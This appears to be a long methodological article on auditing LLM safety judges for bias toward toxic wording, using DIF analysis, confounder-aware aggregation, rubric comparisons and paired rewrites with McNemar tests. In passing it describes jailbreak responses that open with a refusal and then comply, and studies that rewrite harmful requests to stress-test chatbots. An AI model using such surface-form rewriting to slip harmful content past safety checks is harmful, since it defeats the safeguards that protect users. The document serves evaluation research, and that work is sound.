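| Question | DIF, human marking | DIF, AI marking | Change in intercept, reference group | Change in intercept, focal group | DASB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

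Question 1 has strong DIF under both human and AI marking, but its DASB is almost zero because the AI system reproduces the DIF found under human marking. For an LLM judge, a DASB of zero would mean that the judge reacts to toxic wording as people do, not that it is fair. On question 3, the AI system adds a bias of its own. The package still labels both questions "stable DIF", because it flags both under each kind of marking. Hait warns that these labels are only descriptive and recommends the DASB test for detecting a change.

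To audit a judge, a researcher could use the package with rubric questions as the items and wording as the group. Suppose that on every question, toxic wording raises the judge's log-odds of "yes" by 0.8 more than it raises people's. With the "common" setting, the DASB would be 0.8 for every question. With the "linked" setting, the package would estimate the shift that the questions share, which is the bias the researcher wants to find, then subtract it and report values near zero.

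The function that starts from raw scores uses the linked setting by default, which is sensible for school tests. In Hait's simulations, the AI system's marks discriminated 20% less sharply than human marks, and the groups differed in ability by half a standard deviation. The common setting then raised false alarms about 16% of the time, while the linked setting kept them to the intended 5%. An auditor of toxic wording should probably use the common setting, but would first need to check that the judge's and people's answers discriminate equally well.

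### Human raters as an anchor

Human ratings can serve as an anchor, as they do for the hate speech scale in the previous section, if the raters respond to harm and not to wording. If the raters have a bias of 0.5, the analysis subtracts 0.5 from every judge's bias, and the three judges' biases appear to be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Judge B then seems to multiply the odds of flagging toxic wording by 1.6 instead of 2.7. If the raters' bias were 1.0, judge B would look fair, and if it were 1.5, all three judges would look lenient.

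Past toxicity labels give good reason to worry about shared bias. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that annotators were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when told that its author probably spoke African American English. In 2022, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues also cite a 2019 study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, in which classifiers trained on each of five sets of human-labelled tweets called African American English abusive at substantially higher rates.

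These studies concern dialect and racist language, so they don't measure how much swearing or insults affect human ratings of harm. But they show that the form of a text can affect raters' labels, and that the size of this effect depends on who the raters are and what they know. With raters whose bias is 0.2, the three judges' biases would appear to be 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. With raters whose bias is 0.8, they would appear to be 0, 0.2 and 0.4. An auditor could therefore mistake a change in the raters for a change in the judges.

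The derivation at the start of this section applies equally to people, so adding more human raters who share a bias would not remove it, and analysing their disagreements would not reveal it.

Several different anchors are safer than one. Wallin and Huang point out that a shift in the latent variable can satisfy a single wrong anchor exactly, but a model with several anchors will generally fit worse if some of them are wrong. For example, an auditor could combine ordinary harm ratings with factual checklist questions, such as whether the text asks for a security code. If toxic wording inflates the ratings but not the checklist answers, no single value of c will fit both. If it inflates both equally, the model will fit well and the auditor won't be able to detect the bias from the fit.

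### Modelling the shared influence with CARE

*CARE* ("confounder-aware aggregation for reliable evaluation") combines the scores of several judges without needing correct labels. It assumes that the scores reflect both the true quality of a text and confounders, which are other influences, such as length and writing style, that affect several judges at once. In an audit of harmfulness verdicts, harm would take the place of quality, and toxic wording would be a possible confounder.

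The method starts from the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of covariances between the judges' scores. It splits this matrix into two parts:

precision matrix = S − L.

Most entries of S are zero, and the rest represent direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model. L represents hidden factors that affect many judges, and it has low rank because there are only a few of these factors.

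*CARE*'s next step depends on the type of judgment. For numerical scores, CARE-SVD extracts the factors from L, selects one to represent quality and weights the judges by their relation to it. For yes/no verdicts and preferences, CARE-Tensor uses S to sort the judges into three groups that should be independent of one another once quality and the confounder are fixed. It uses the patterns across these groups to estimate the judges' average scores for each combination of quality and confounder. It can then calculate the probability that a given text is high quality.

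The researchers tested *CARE* on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 fairly small LLMs. CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest reported improvement was 26.8% over a majority vote, compared with about 9% over a plain average on the same dataset. The two datasets closest to harmfulness verdicts gave mixed results.

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Plain average | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
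|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 69.1% | 69.0% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Safer of two responses (PKU-SAFER) | 69.8% | 71.7% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |

The improvement on Civil Comments does not show that *CARE* removes the effect of toxic wording, because accuracy there means agreement with human labels, which may also depend on wording. The toxicity prompt also requires the judges to respond to wording.

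In a test more relevant to style, the researchers measured how much the combined score, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed when responses had emojis, decorative formatting or a fake citation added. Decoration changed the score by 0.38 points with CARE-SVD and 0.51 with a plain average. Fake citations changed it by 0.23 points with CARE-SVD and 0.33 with a plain average. *CARE* therefore reduced the effect of superficial features but did not eliminate it.

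### When toxicity looks like quality

The factors are unlabeled, so *CARE* needs a rule for deciding which one is quality. By default, CARE-SVD selects the strongest shared factor, on the reasoning that quality affects all the judges while confounders are usually weaker or affect only some of them. If toxic wording influences the judges more strongly than harm does, this rule will select toxicity.

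Suppose three judges react only to harm and six react only to toxic wording, all with the same strength. If harm and toxic wording vary equally and independently, toxic wording is the stronger factor because it affects twice as many judges. *CARE* would select it as the quality factor and rely on the six judges that ignore harm. An alternative rule in the paper selects the factor that affects the judges most evenly, but it would probably select toxic wording too. Even if every judge reacts to both, toxic wording could be the stronger factor when most texts are harmless but their wording ranges from friendly to obscene.

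A bias that affects every judge equally causes a deeper problem. Suppose each judge's score is

0.5 × harm + 0.8 × toxicity + noise,

where harm and toxicity are independent and each has a variance of 1. All the judges combine the two in the same proportions, so there is only one shared factor to find, and 72% of its variance comes from toxicity. *CARE* has no separate harm factor to choose.

The paper's proof for numerical scores excludes a bias that every judge shares. It assumes that the factors' effects on the judges are orthogonal, meaning that the products of each judge's sensitivities to two factors add up to zero across the panel. If every judge gives higher scores both for harm and for toxic wording, all the products are positive and can't add up to zero. The proof allows small departures from orthogonality, but a bias shared by the whole panel is a large one.

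When the strongest factor may not be quality, the researchers suggest using a small set of texts with human ratings to identify which factor corresponds to quality. This requires less of the raters than measuring γ. Raters with a bias of 0.5 could still identify the harm factor if they respond more to harm than to wording. The set should include polite scams and rude but harmless complaints, because both factors would match the ratings if the rude texts were always the harmful ones. Even a well-chosen set can only help *CARE* choose between factors it has already separated. If all the judges mix harm and toxicity in the same proportions, the auditor needs human ratings to estimate the bias itself, and any bias in those ratings will carry over into the result.

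## When toxic wording is part of the harm

A DIF audit assumes that the grouping feature is irrelevant to what the judge should measure. That is reasonable for cricket and fractions, because knowing the rules of cricket isn't part of understanding fractions. The assumption is less safe for toxic wording, because an insult can be what makes a text harmful. A judge that flags the insulting version of a text more often may therefore be correct.

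### Three kinds of harm

Instructions for a crime do much the same damage in any tone. A guide to disabling a car alarm works equally well with or without swearwords, so a judge that flagged the one with swearwords more often would be wrong. There are a few exceptions. The phone script for robbing Mrs Hall would probably fail if it swore at her, so the rude script is less harmful than the polite one if the rubric counts how useful a text is to a criminal. Hostile words in a request can also reveal a motive, as when somebody asks how to get into "that bitch's flat" instead of "a flat".

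In harassment, the insult may be the whole harm. "You made a mistake in the accounts" is criticism, while "You made a mistake in the accounts, you worthless cretin" is abuse. A judge that gave both the same score under an anti-harassment policy would be wrong. But toxic wording is harassment only when it is aimed at someone. A colleague who writes "I made a fucking mistake in the accounts" is not harassing anyone, so the judge should ignore the swearing.

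Hate speech falls between these cases. The policy that Alloula and colleagues gave their judges treats content as high severity, and therefore unsafe, if it explicitly or implicitly supports a hateful ideology. A polite argument for barring an ethnic group from public schools is already unsafe under this policy, so adding a slur doesn't change the correct yes/no verdict. A judge that flagged only the version with the slur would be wrong about the polite one. On a graded scale, however, the slur may justify a higher score. The Measuring Hate Speech scale works this way because it includes questions about whether a comment is insulting or humiliating.

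Style can also affect severity in less obvious cases. Under the same policy, content about self-harm is low severity if it is news, academic work, statistics or a resource for victims, and high severity otherwise. The same facts could therefore be low severity in a journal article and high severity in a private message.

### DIF as a second dimension

Psychometricians have an explanation of DIF that fits these cases. Ackerman and Ma (2024), in *Examining Differential Item Functioning from a Multidimensional IRT Perspective*, trace it to several authors, including Ackerman (1992) and Shealy and Stout (1993). The explanation starts from the two latent variables behind SIBTEST: the target ability, θ₁, and anything else that affects the answers, θ₂.

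In this account, the item follows the same rule for everybody. A group's chance of success at a given θ₁ is an average over the values of θ₂ in that group:

P(X = 1 | θ₁, group) = average of P(X = 1 | θ₁, θ₂) over the members of the group with that θ₁.

The averages differ only if the item depends on θ₂ and the groups differ in θ₂ at the same θ₁, a combination that Ackerman and Ma call a "perfect storm".

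Suppose a judge reacts to insults but not to swearing, and an auditor compares texts with and without swearing. Among texts with the same θ₁, the judge flags 27% of those without an insult and 50% of those with one. If 10% of the texts without swearing and 60% of the texts with swearing contain an insult, the judge flags 29% of the first group and 41% of the second. The auditor finds DIF for swearing, although swearing has no effect on the judge. The gap would disappear in a collection where insults were equally common in both groups.

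An auditor could also easily pick the wrong second dimension in this example. Wu, in *Does DIF signal a lack of essential unidimensionality?*, objects that researchers often attribute DIF to an extra dimension when they have shown only that group membership affected the measurement, an effect that many other hypotheses could explain. Sweary texts might be shorter, for instance, or come from forums with different topics. Roussos and Stout (1996), in *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm*, recommend forming a hypothesis about the dimension and testing it on a bundle of items that measure similar things. An auditor could put rubric questions about insults in one bundle and questions about practical help with a crime in another, then test each with SIBTEST. If swearing appeared to shift only the answers about insults, the auditor would have a reason to look at insults instead of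 swearing.

DIF is called benign if the second dimension is part of what the test should measure, and adverse if it is not. For example, reading skill is a nuisance in an arithmetic test but a legitimate part of a test of solving written problems. For a judge, whether DIF is benign or adverse depends on how much weight the rubric gives to wording.

Let θ₁ be the harm a text does apart from its wording, and let t be 1 for toxic wording and 0 for plain wording. If the rubric adds w to the harm of toxic texts, then

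harm under the rubric = θ₁ + wt.

Suppose the judge's log-odds of a flag are θ₁ + kt, where k is the judge's weight for wording. If a toxic text and a plain text have the same harm H under the rubric, the log-odds are H − w + k for the toxic text and H for the plain one. The DIF is the difference, k − w. The table shows the result for a judge with k = 1 under three invented values of w.

| Rubric | Weight of wording (w) | DIF (k − w) | Odds of a flag for toxic wording at equal harm |
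|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a crime | 0 | +1 | 2.7 times as high |
| Hate speech, graded | 1 | 0 | The same |
| Harassment | 2 | −1 | 0.37 times as high |

The judge reacts to wording in the same way in every row, yet it is too harsh under one rubric, fair under another and too lenient under the third. The algebra is the same as for a bias that every judge shares, where the auditor lacked the information to find the size of the bias. But no amount of information about the judge would settle w, because w is a decision about what to count as harm. Shealy and Stout made a similar point when they called choosing items that measure only the target ability "really an issue of construct validity", meaning whether a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure.

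If an auditor of harassment verdicts matched texts on θ₁ alone, this judge would show DIF of +1, all of it benign. Also matching on the insults would remove benign DIF from a judge that weighed them correctly, and show that this judge gives them too little weight. DIF can also be partly benign. With k = 3 and w = 2, two thirds of the judge's reaction to wording is legitimate and one third is excessive.

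### Rubrics that disagree

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) use a distinction from the social sciences between a background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word, and a systematised concept, which is the precise definition researchers adopt. "Harm" is a background concept, and a rubric should turn it into a systematised one. The prompts that Yang and colleagues compared define harm in different ways, and some don't make clear how much wording should count.

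Suppose a user asks how to steal a neighbour's puppy, and a chatbot refuses and calls the user a pathetic creep. Under the prompt from the jailbreak benchmark JailbreakBench, this reply is safe because it gives no harmful details that answer the request. Another prompt defines safe output as free from toxicity, which would make the reply unsafe because of the insult. But the same prompt also gives the safe score to replies that do not entertain the user's malicious intent, and this reply does not entertain it. An auditor therefore could not say whether a judge using the second prompt was wrong to flag the reply.

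Yang and colleagues' definition counts toxic content as unsafe only if it is also relevant and useful. An insult therefore counts as harm if the user asked for insults, but not if the user asked about something unrelated.

The benchmark *HarmMetric Eval* tests whether a judge ranks four harmful responses to a request above eight harmless ones. Three of the eight are harmful answers to unrelated requests, so a guide to making a bomb counts as harmless if the user asked about something else. On a scale from 0 to 1, ShieldGemma scored at least 0.97 for ranking harmful responses above refusals and other safe responses, but only 0.16 for ranking them above the answers to unrelated requests. The low score is a serious failure under the benchmark's definition, but it may not be one under a policy that forbids dangerous content whatever the user asked for.

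The researchers also gave GPT-4o four different judging prompts, and its overall score ranged from 0.51 to 0.75 depending on the prompt. With one prompt, which had a scale from 1 to 5 and vague rules about relevance, GPT-4o gave an average of 4.7 to responses that merely repeated the request. It gave an average of only 4.0 to harmful responses from one type of jailbreak, which begin with a refusal and then comply. The best of the four prompts told GPT-4o to treat irrelevant or unspecific responses as refusals, and repeated requests then averaged 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

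ROUGE, a simple measure of the words that two texts share, scored 0.82, higher than any LLM judge in the comparison. It had the advantage of a sample harmful answer to each request. The scoring is also strict, since a judge gets credit for a request only if it rates all four harmful responses higher than every safe one. This does not show that counting words is a good way to judge harm in general.

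### Judges that keep their own definition

A clear rubric helps little if the judge doesn't follow it. Under the JailbreakBench prompt, a reply that agrees to help but contains no harmful content is safe. GPT-4o nevertheless gave such replies an average score of 0.96, where 1 means unsafe. For example, it scored "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide to stealing your neighbors puppy" as 1, although no guide followed. A response that described real methods of stealing pets, presented as an academic exploration, averaged 0.67.

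Alloula and colleagues tested more systematically whether judges follow the definition of harm they are given, using ten general-purpose LLMs and three specialised safety judges. Human annotators had recorded each text's harm category and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under any definition based on these. They tried two altered definitions. The "mixed" definition treated all content about self-harm as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. The "strict" definition treated any mention of a harm category as unsafe, even neutral information.

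On a set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts under the altered definitions, but they changed only about 5% on average. Removing the original definition from the prompt barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the judges had been relying on a similar definition of their own. A standard accuracy test would not reveal this, because its definition is usually close to the one the judges already have.

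The researchers then removed all mention of safety and asked the judges to sort the texts into categories 1 and 2, using the same criteria. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered definitions. The table gives their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the two classes of text, so guessing scores 50%.

| Definition | Requests, "safe/unsafe" | Requests, "1/2" | Responses, "safe/unsafe" | Responses, "1/2" |
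|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.2% | 68.1% | 72.6% | 70.8% |
| Mixed | 57.5% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Strict | 54.1% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Neutral labels restored the judges' accuracy on requests under the mixed definition but hardly helped under the strict one. The neutral labels reduced accuracy on responses under the strict definition to the level of guessing. The researchers' measure of steerability counts every changed verdict, correct or not, so a judge with a higher score does not necessarily follow the definition better.

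Judges can follow an unusual definition of unsafe when it doesn't conflict with their own. When only mentions of ball sports counted as unsafe, most judges classified texts about sports and other harmless topics almost perfectly. But when the researchers applied this definition to the multilingual requests, none of which mentioned sport, two Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya still flagged 15% to 45% of them as unsafe.

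Extra information about a text had a limited effect too. Annotators wrote explanations for 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024. These explanations raised the judges' average F1 score, which combines missed harm and false flags, by 0.06. Similar explanations of regional terms in the multilingual requests gave no consistent benefit, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Judges changed their verdicts more often when a text contained rare words. Reclaimed slurs are familiar words with a strong association with harm, so telling a judge that the speakers are friends who use the word affectionately may do little, although the study did not test this.

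The audit compares texts that human raters found equally harmful under the rubric. A judge that ignores the definition may rate these texts very differently for reasons unrelated to wording, and the audit can mistake this for an effect of wording. Suppose an auditor uses the mixed definition and compares texts that are safe under it. Half of the plainly worded texts and a tenth of the toxically worded ones mention self-harm. The judge still treats self-harm as unsafe, so it flags 80% of the texts that mention it and 10% of the others, whatever their wording. It therefore flags 45% of the plain texts and 17% of the toxic ones, and appears lenient towards toxic wording. Matching texts on the category of harm as well as its severity would remove this false effect.

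Matching can't help if the judge's own definition of harm includes rudeness. A developer might respond to a poor audit by telling the judge to ignore tone. This sets w to zero but may leave k and every verdict unchanged. When Yue and Vance told Claude Haiku 5.5 that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, it behaved similarly, and its distortion of the trend became slightly worse.

An auditor can check for the problem by running the judge twice on the same texts, first with a rubric that counts insults as harm and then with one that excludes them. If the judge follows the rubric, k should fall by as much as w does. Alloula and colleagues tested altered definitions, but none concerned wording, so their study does not show how far k would move.

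### The discriminant validity argument

Chehbouni and colleagues argue more broadly that safety judges have a limited understanding of safety and rely on loosely related signs, such as whether a response looks like a refusal. This is a problem of discriminant validity, which an instrument lacks if its scores also reflect concepts it is not supposed to measure. They cite evidence that LLM judges confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance, and they point to the experiments in which an apology made a response seem safer.

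The apology is a strong example of wording that doesn't change the harm, because adding one to the same answer makes nobody safer. Swearing in instructions for a crime would be an equally good example. Under a harassment policy, though, toxic wording and harm should overlap, so a judge's sensitivity to insults is not evidence that it confuses the two.

The claim about limited understanding is also disputable. In Alloula and colleagues' relabelling experiment, the judges applied the mixed definition to requests much better when the labels were "1" and "2". They must therefore have understood the definition well enough to use it, and the word "unsafe" seems to have triggered a habit that overrode it. Not every judge relies on superficial signs either, since the apology barely affected Command R Plus. These results challenge the explanation for the failure more than the failure itself, because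 a judge that understands harm but reacts to tone out of habit still lacks discriminant validity.

To test a judge for this, an auditor could have people rate the same texts separately for harm and for rudeness. Suppose the two human ratings correlate at 0.5, and the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the harm ratings. If the judge responded only to harm and the relations were linear, its scores would correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 with the rudeness ratings. A correlation of 0.6 would suggest that rudeness affects the judge directly, although random errors in the harm ratings could also raise it. The same test works for harassment if the people rating harm follow the harassment policy. Their ratings then already include the harm done by insults, so a higher correlation than expected would mean that the judge gives rudeness more weight than the policy does.

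## Rewriting texts instead of matching them

Test developers match candidates on ability because they can't change a candidate's sex or first language and repeat the test. An auditor of an LLM judge can make the equivalent change by rewriting a text in harsher or milder words, keeping its harm the same, and running the judge on both versions. The auditor can then attribute a consistent difference between the two verdicts to the rewriting, without needing to know how harmful the text is.

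### A causal account of item fairness

Suk and Lyu (2026), in *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness*, start from the statistician Paul Holland's maxim, "no causation without manipulation". By this standard, a candidate's sex can't be the cause of DIF, because nobody can change it and see what happens. One of their examples is a question about a basketball team's results, from the SAT, an American university admission test. About 27% more boys than girls answered it correctly, the largest gap between the sexes on the 1987 test. The basketball setting could be a cause by Holland's standard, because a test developer can replace it with another setting.

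Suk and Lyu therefore split group membership into components that somebody could change. "Separable DIF" is the difference in responses between two hypothetical worlds that differ only in one of these components. Another of their questions requires pupils to know that a bicycle has two wheels and a tricycle three. Pupils who are still learning English may fail it because they don't know the words, or because language barriers in the classroom have held back their mathematics. Only the first reason makes the question unfair. Suk and Lyu take this approach because standard DIF analyses cannot explain why unfairness occurs, as they write in their other 2026 paper, *Rethinking Item Fairness Using Single World Intervention Graphs*.

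For a judge, the equivalent quantity at a given level of harm is the average of

verdict with toxic wording − verdict with plain wording.

School data show each candidate's result under only one of the two conditions being compared, so Suk and Lyu estimate the difference with machine-learning methods. An auditor can rewrite a text and obtain the LLM judge's verdict on both versions.

Toxic wording also has several components, including swearing and insults. Under a harassment policy, an auditor testing whether a judge reacts unfairly to style should edit only swearing that isn't aimed at anyone and leave insults alone, because removing an insult also removes harm.

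### The paired design

An audit of this kind has six steps:

1. Choose texts from every category and level of harm that the judge will meet, some with plain wording and some with toxic wording.
2. Rewrite each text in the opposite style. As a control, paraphrase some texts without changing their style.
3. Have people check that the harm is unchanged, and drop the pairs that fail.
4. Put all the versions in random order.
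5. Have the judge score each version in a separate call, several times.
6. Compare the two versions of each text.

In *Identifying Biases in Large Language Model Assessment of Linguistically Diverse Texts*, Meng, Karumbaiah and colleagues (2025) tried much of this procedure on 5,875 school essays. They told GPT-4o to mark the content and ignore language errors. A program then misspelt between 20% and 80% of the eligible words, or replaced them with Spanish words, and GPT-4o marked the essays again. Heavier editing generally lowered the marks more, and spelling mistakes had the largest effect. But any word could be misspelt, while only nouns could be swapped for Spanish ones, so the same percentage produced more misspellings than Spanish words.

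GPT-4o also marked every original twice. The second mark was needed because the researchers had sorted the essays into four groups by their first mark, and the weakest group included essays that had scored low by bad luck. Their second marks tended to rise without editing, an effect called regression to the mean. Most kinds of editing seemed to improve the marks in this group, but the unedited essays improved more, so the effect of the edits was negative. An auditor who sorts texts by the judge's own scores should likewise compare the rewritten version's score with a second score of the original.

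Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In the weakest group, one essay's mark rose from 0.15 to 0.60 after editing, on a scale from 0 to 1, and another's fell from 0.45 to 0. Marks varied more after editing than between two readings of the same essay, so an audit should report the spread of the changes as well as their average.

A judge may flag a rewritten text because it reads unnaturally, and rewriting in both directions helps separate this effect from the effect of toxic wording. Suppose a toxic rewrite raises the flag rate of plain texts by 14 percentage points, and a plain rewrite lowers the flag rate of toxic texts by 8. If toxic wording adds t points and rewriting of any kind adds r, then t + r = 14 and t − r = 8, so toxic wording adds 11 points and rewriting adds 3. This assumes toxic wording affects both kinds of text equally. If it does, the control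 paraphrases should also raise the flag rate by about 3 points.

### McNemar's test for flags

Suppose a judge gives yes/no verdicts on 400 pairs.

| | Toxic version flagged | Toxic version passed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version flagged | 120 | 14 |
| Plain version passed | 46 | 220 |

The judge flags 166 toxic versions (41.5%) and 134 plain ones (33.5%), a gap of 8 points. The 340 pairs with matching verdicts contribute nothing to this gap. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the other 60. If wording made no difference, about half of them should go each way. The test statistic is

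(46 − 14)² / (46 + 14) = 17.1,

far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 12 points. An analysis that ignored the pairing would need more than three times as many texts for the same precision.

The ratio 46/14, or 3.3, estimates how much toxic wording multiplies the odds of a flag for an individual text. In the logistic model for a judge with bias γ, the chance of flagging only the toxic version divided by the chance of flagging only the plain one is exp(γ), because the text's harm and the judge's severity cancel. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure also gives 3.3 if each text's two versions form their own band. The overall flag rates give an odds ratio of only 1.4, because the judge would flag or pass many of the texts however they were worded.

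When few pairs disagree, an exact version of the test is safer. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used it to test chatbots instead of judges, rewriting 370 harmful requests in four ways and checking whether the responses became unsafe. In one of their 20 tests, 24 responses became unsafe and 2 became safe, a split that chance would produce about once in 95,000 tests. But half of the tests had 26 or fewer disagreeing pairs, and the researchers estimate they could reliably detect only splits of about 78 to 22 or more uneven. An auditor should therefore plan for enough disagreeing pairs, which may require many more texts.

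### A paired model for scores

For graded scores, the simplest analysis subtracts the plain version's score from the toxic version's and averages the differences. A mixed-effects model extends this to several judges. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) used one to test whether judges change their scores when a label presents a text as their own work or somebody else's. Replacing the label with the wording of the version, and the true author with the wording of the original, gives

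score = β₀ + β₁T + β₂O + β₃TO + judge effect + text effect.

T is 1 for a toxic version, and O is 1 if the original was toxic. The text effect accounts for everything the two versions share, including their harm. β₁ is the effect of toxic wording on texts that were originally plain, and β₃ is the effect on texts that were originally toxic minus β₁. In the example with changes of 14 and 8 points, β₃ would be −6, which is minus twice the effect of rewriting.

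The published model lets judges differ in their average score but not in their reaction to the label. An audit should also let the effect of wording vary between judges and between texts, because otherwise the standard errors may be too small.

### What pairs show that matching cannot

In the Mantel-Haenszel example, random errors in human harm ratings made a fair judge look biased. That can't happen with rewritten pairs, because harm cancels when a judge's scores for the two texts in a pair are compared. The comparison also reveals any bias that every judge shares. In the earlier three-judge panel, rewritten pairs with equal harm would recover the true biases of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2.

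This works only if the rewriting doesn't change how harmful the texts are. If the toxic rewrites were more harmful by 0.3, the estimates would be 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5, and the error would not be detectable from the verdicts. Rewriting replaces the unknown constant in the panel analysis with another unknown, how much the rewriter changed the harm. This one is easier to investigate because people can read both versions.

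Rewriting also doesn't show how much wording should count. The difference within a pair measures k, the weight the judge gives to wording, so the auditor still has to subtract w, the weight the rubric gives to it.

### Checking the rewrites

Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check whether each rewritten request kept its harmful intent. It approved 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82% of the rewrites that turned the request into an indirect or hypothetical question. The chatbots' responses to indirect questions therefore looked safer partly because some of those questions had lost their harmful intent. The main result barely changed when the researchers kept only the approved rewrites.

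As they acknowledge, the same LLM judged both the intent and the responses, so the check was partly circular. In an audit of toxic wording, a judge that mistakes rudeness for harm would rate the rude rewrites as more harmful than the originals, and the auditor would discard the pairs that reveal the bias. Human checkers with a similar bias would cause the same problem. It is safer to show people both versions and ask factual questions, such as whether both threaten the same person or give the same instructions.

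Even a small share of bad rewrites can change the result. Suppose 20 of the 400 toxic rewrites in the McNemar example had become harmful and the judge was right to flag them. Removing those pairs would change the split from 46–14 to 26–14 and lower the test statistic to 3.6, which is no longer significant. An approval rate of 95% is therefore reassuring only if the auditor removes the other 5%.

Zhou and colleagues also checked for random variation by sending each original request five times to two of the chatbots. The wording of the responses often changed, but the safety label stayed the same for all 370 requests. A judge may be less stable, which an auditor can check by having it score the same texts repeatedly.

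Producing the rewrites can also introduce errors. Safety-trained LLMs often distort harmful requests or refuse to rewrite them, so Zhou and colleagues used machine translation and a rule-based program for three of their four methods. Neither can make a text ruder on demand, so that task requires human writers or an LLM that does not refuse. Faults in generated texts can also go unnoticed. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit cut some LLM-written test answers to a few words, and the faulty texts produced a statistically robust cross-lingual effect of 32 points. Reading a sample of the texts or comparing their lengths usually reveals such a fault, but a significance test can't.

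Even carefully checked rewrites can have problems. Meng and colleagues advise caution about their own results because their edits may not resemble what multilingual pupils write. A harsher version of a text may also contain more exclamation marks and more uses of "you", and adding "you" was enough to change verdicts in the pronoun experiment. The measured effect then reflects all these changes together. Separate versions with only swearwords added, only insults added and both added would show which feature matters, although such narrow edits may sound more artificial than a free rewrite.

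### False bias from bounded scales

If a judge ignores wording, the two versions of a text should get the same score on average, even on a scale with a ceiling. But the ceiling can make a judge look biased when it isn't if an auditor compares two effects, such as the effect of swearing on scores for comments about companies and its effect on scores for comments about religious groups. The difference between the two effects is called a difference-in-differences.

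Suppose a judge gives each text an internal harm score, and toxic wording always adds 1 to it. The judge reports the score on a scale from 1 to 5, so it reports anything above 5 as 5.

| Comments about | Scores, plain version | Scores, toxic version | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Half 2, half 3 | Half 3, half 4 | +1.0 |
| Religious groups | Half 4, half 5 | All 5 | +0.5 |

The judge reacts as strongly to swearing in comments about religious groups as in the other comments, but the difference-in-differences of −0.5 makes its reaction appear only half as strong. Adding more texts would only make this false result more statistically significant.

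*Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (Yamauchi, 2020) explains that the usual difference-in-differences method assumes linearity, which is inappropriate for ordered categories. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced numbers distorts estimated effects, and that more data can't fix this.

The bottom of a scale can cause the same problem. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them like friends or partners. It pre-registered comparisons between treatment and control conversations and ran them with two LLM judges. The main judge gave control conversations an average score of 0.29, but the second judge rarely gave a 0, so its control average was 1.21.

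| Result | Main judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Significant results, first set of tests | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Negative effects, second set of tests | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 |

The second judge scored both Claude models as encouraging such attachment less in the treatment conversations than in the controls. The paper attributes these reversals to a floor effect, but a floor usually shrinks differences instead of reversing them. The rubric may explain the reversals better, since the second judge seems to have applied a clause meant for one group of signals to all seven. The paper treats the ranking of the chatbots as its main finding because the two judges' rankings correlated at 0.98.

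One remedy is a Tobit model, which treats a score of 5 as "5 or more" and estimates the effect on the underlying impression. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how personalised AI scenarios affect people's attitudes to policy, compared Tobit estimates with ordinary ones. On one question, about 27% of people chose the top answer with or without the treatment, and the two estimates were identical. In the second experiment, the treatment raised the share of top answers by 7 to 11 percentage points on every attitude question, and the Tobit estimates were larger. For the comments about religious groups, the share of top scores rises from 50% to 100%, so an ordinary estimate may be too small there too. But because every toxic version scores 5, the data don't show how far above 5 the underlying impressions are, and a Tobit estimate would depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

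An auditor can also repeat the analysis on texts whose scores are far from either end of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studied how seeing an earlier score affects a judge, found that scores that were not near the ceiling still fell by an average of 0.23 points, so the ceiling alone did not explain the fall. To avoid regression to the mean, the auditor should use scores from one run of the judge to select texts and measure the effect in other runs.

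Flag rates are bounded too, so equal shifts in log-odds can look unequal in percentage points. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend logit models, among others, for outcomes with a limited range. Another safeguard is to calculate the result on several scales. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compared a rise in accuracy from 17% to 62% on easy benchmark items with a rise from 57% to 66% on real data. The first rise was larger on both scales, by 36 percentage points and by 1.7 in log-odds.

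A difference-in-differences can also arise only because the conditions contain different texts. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of demographic bias in LLM decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage, found an apparent link between the wording of the instructions and the effect of race. Among applications that appeared under both wordings, the two estimates were −0.01 and −0.02 rating points, with confidence intervals that included zero. The audit also set a margin in advance for treating an effect as negligible, which was 0.090 points for ratings. An auditor who wants to call a judge fair needs such a margin, because a non-significant result may only mean there were too few texts.

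### Combining rewriting with DIF

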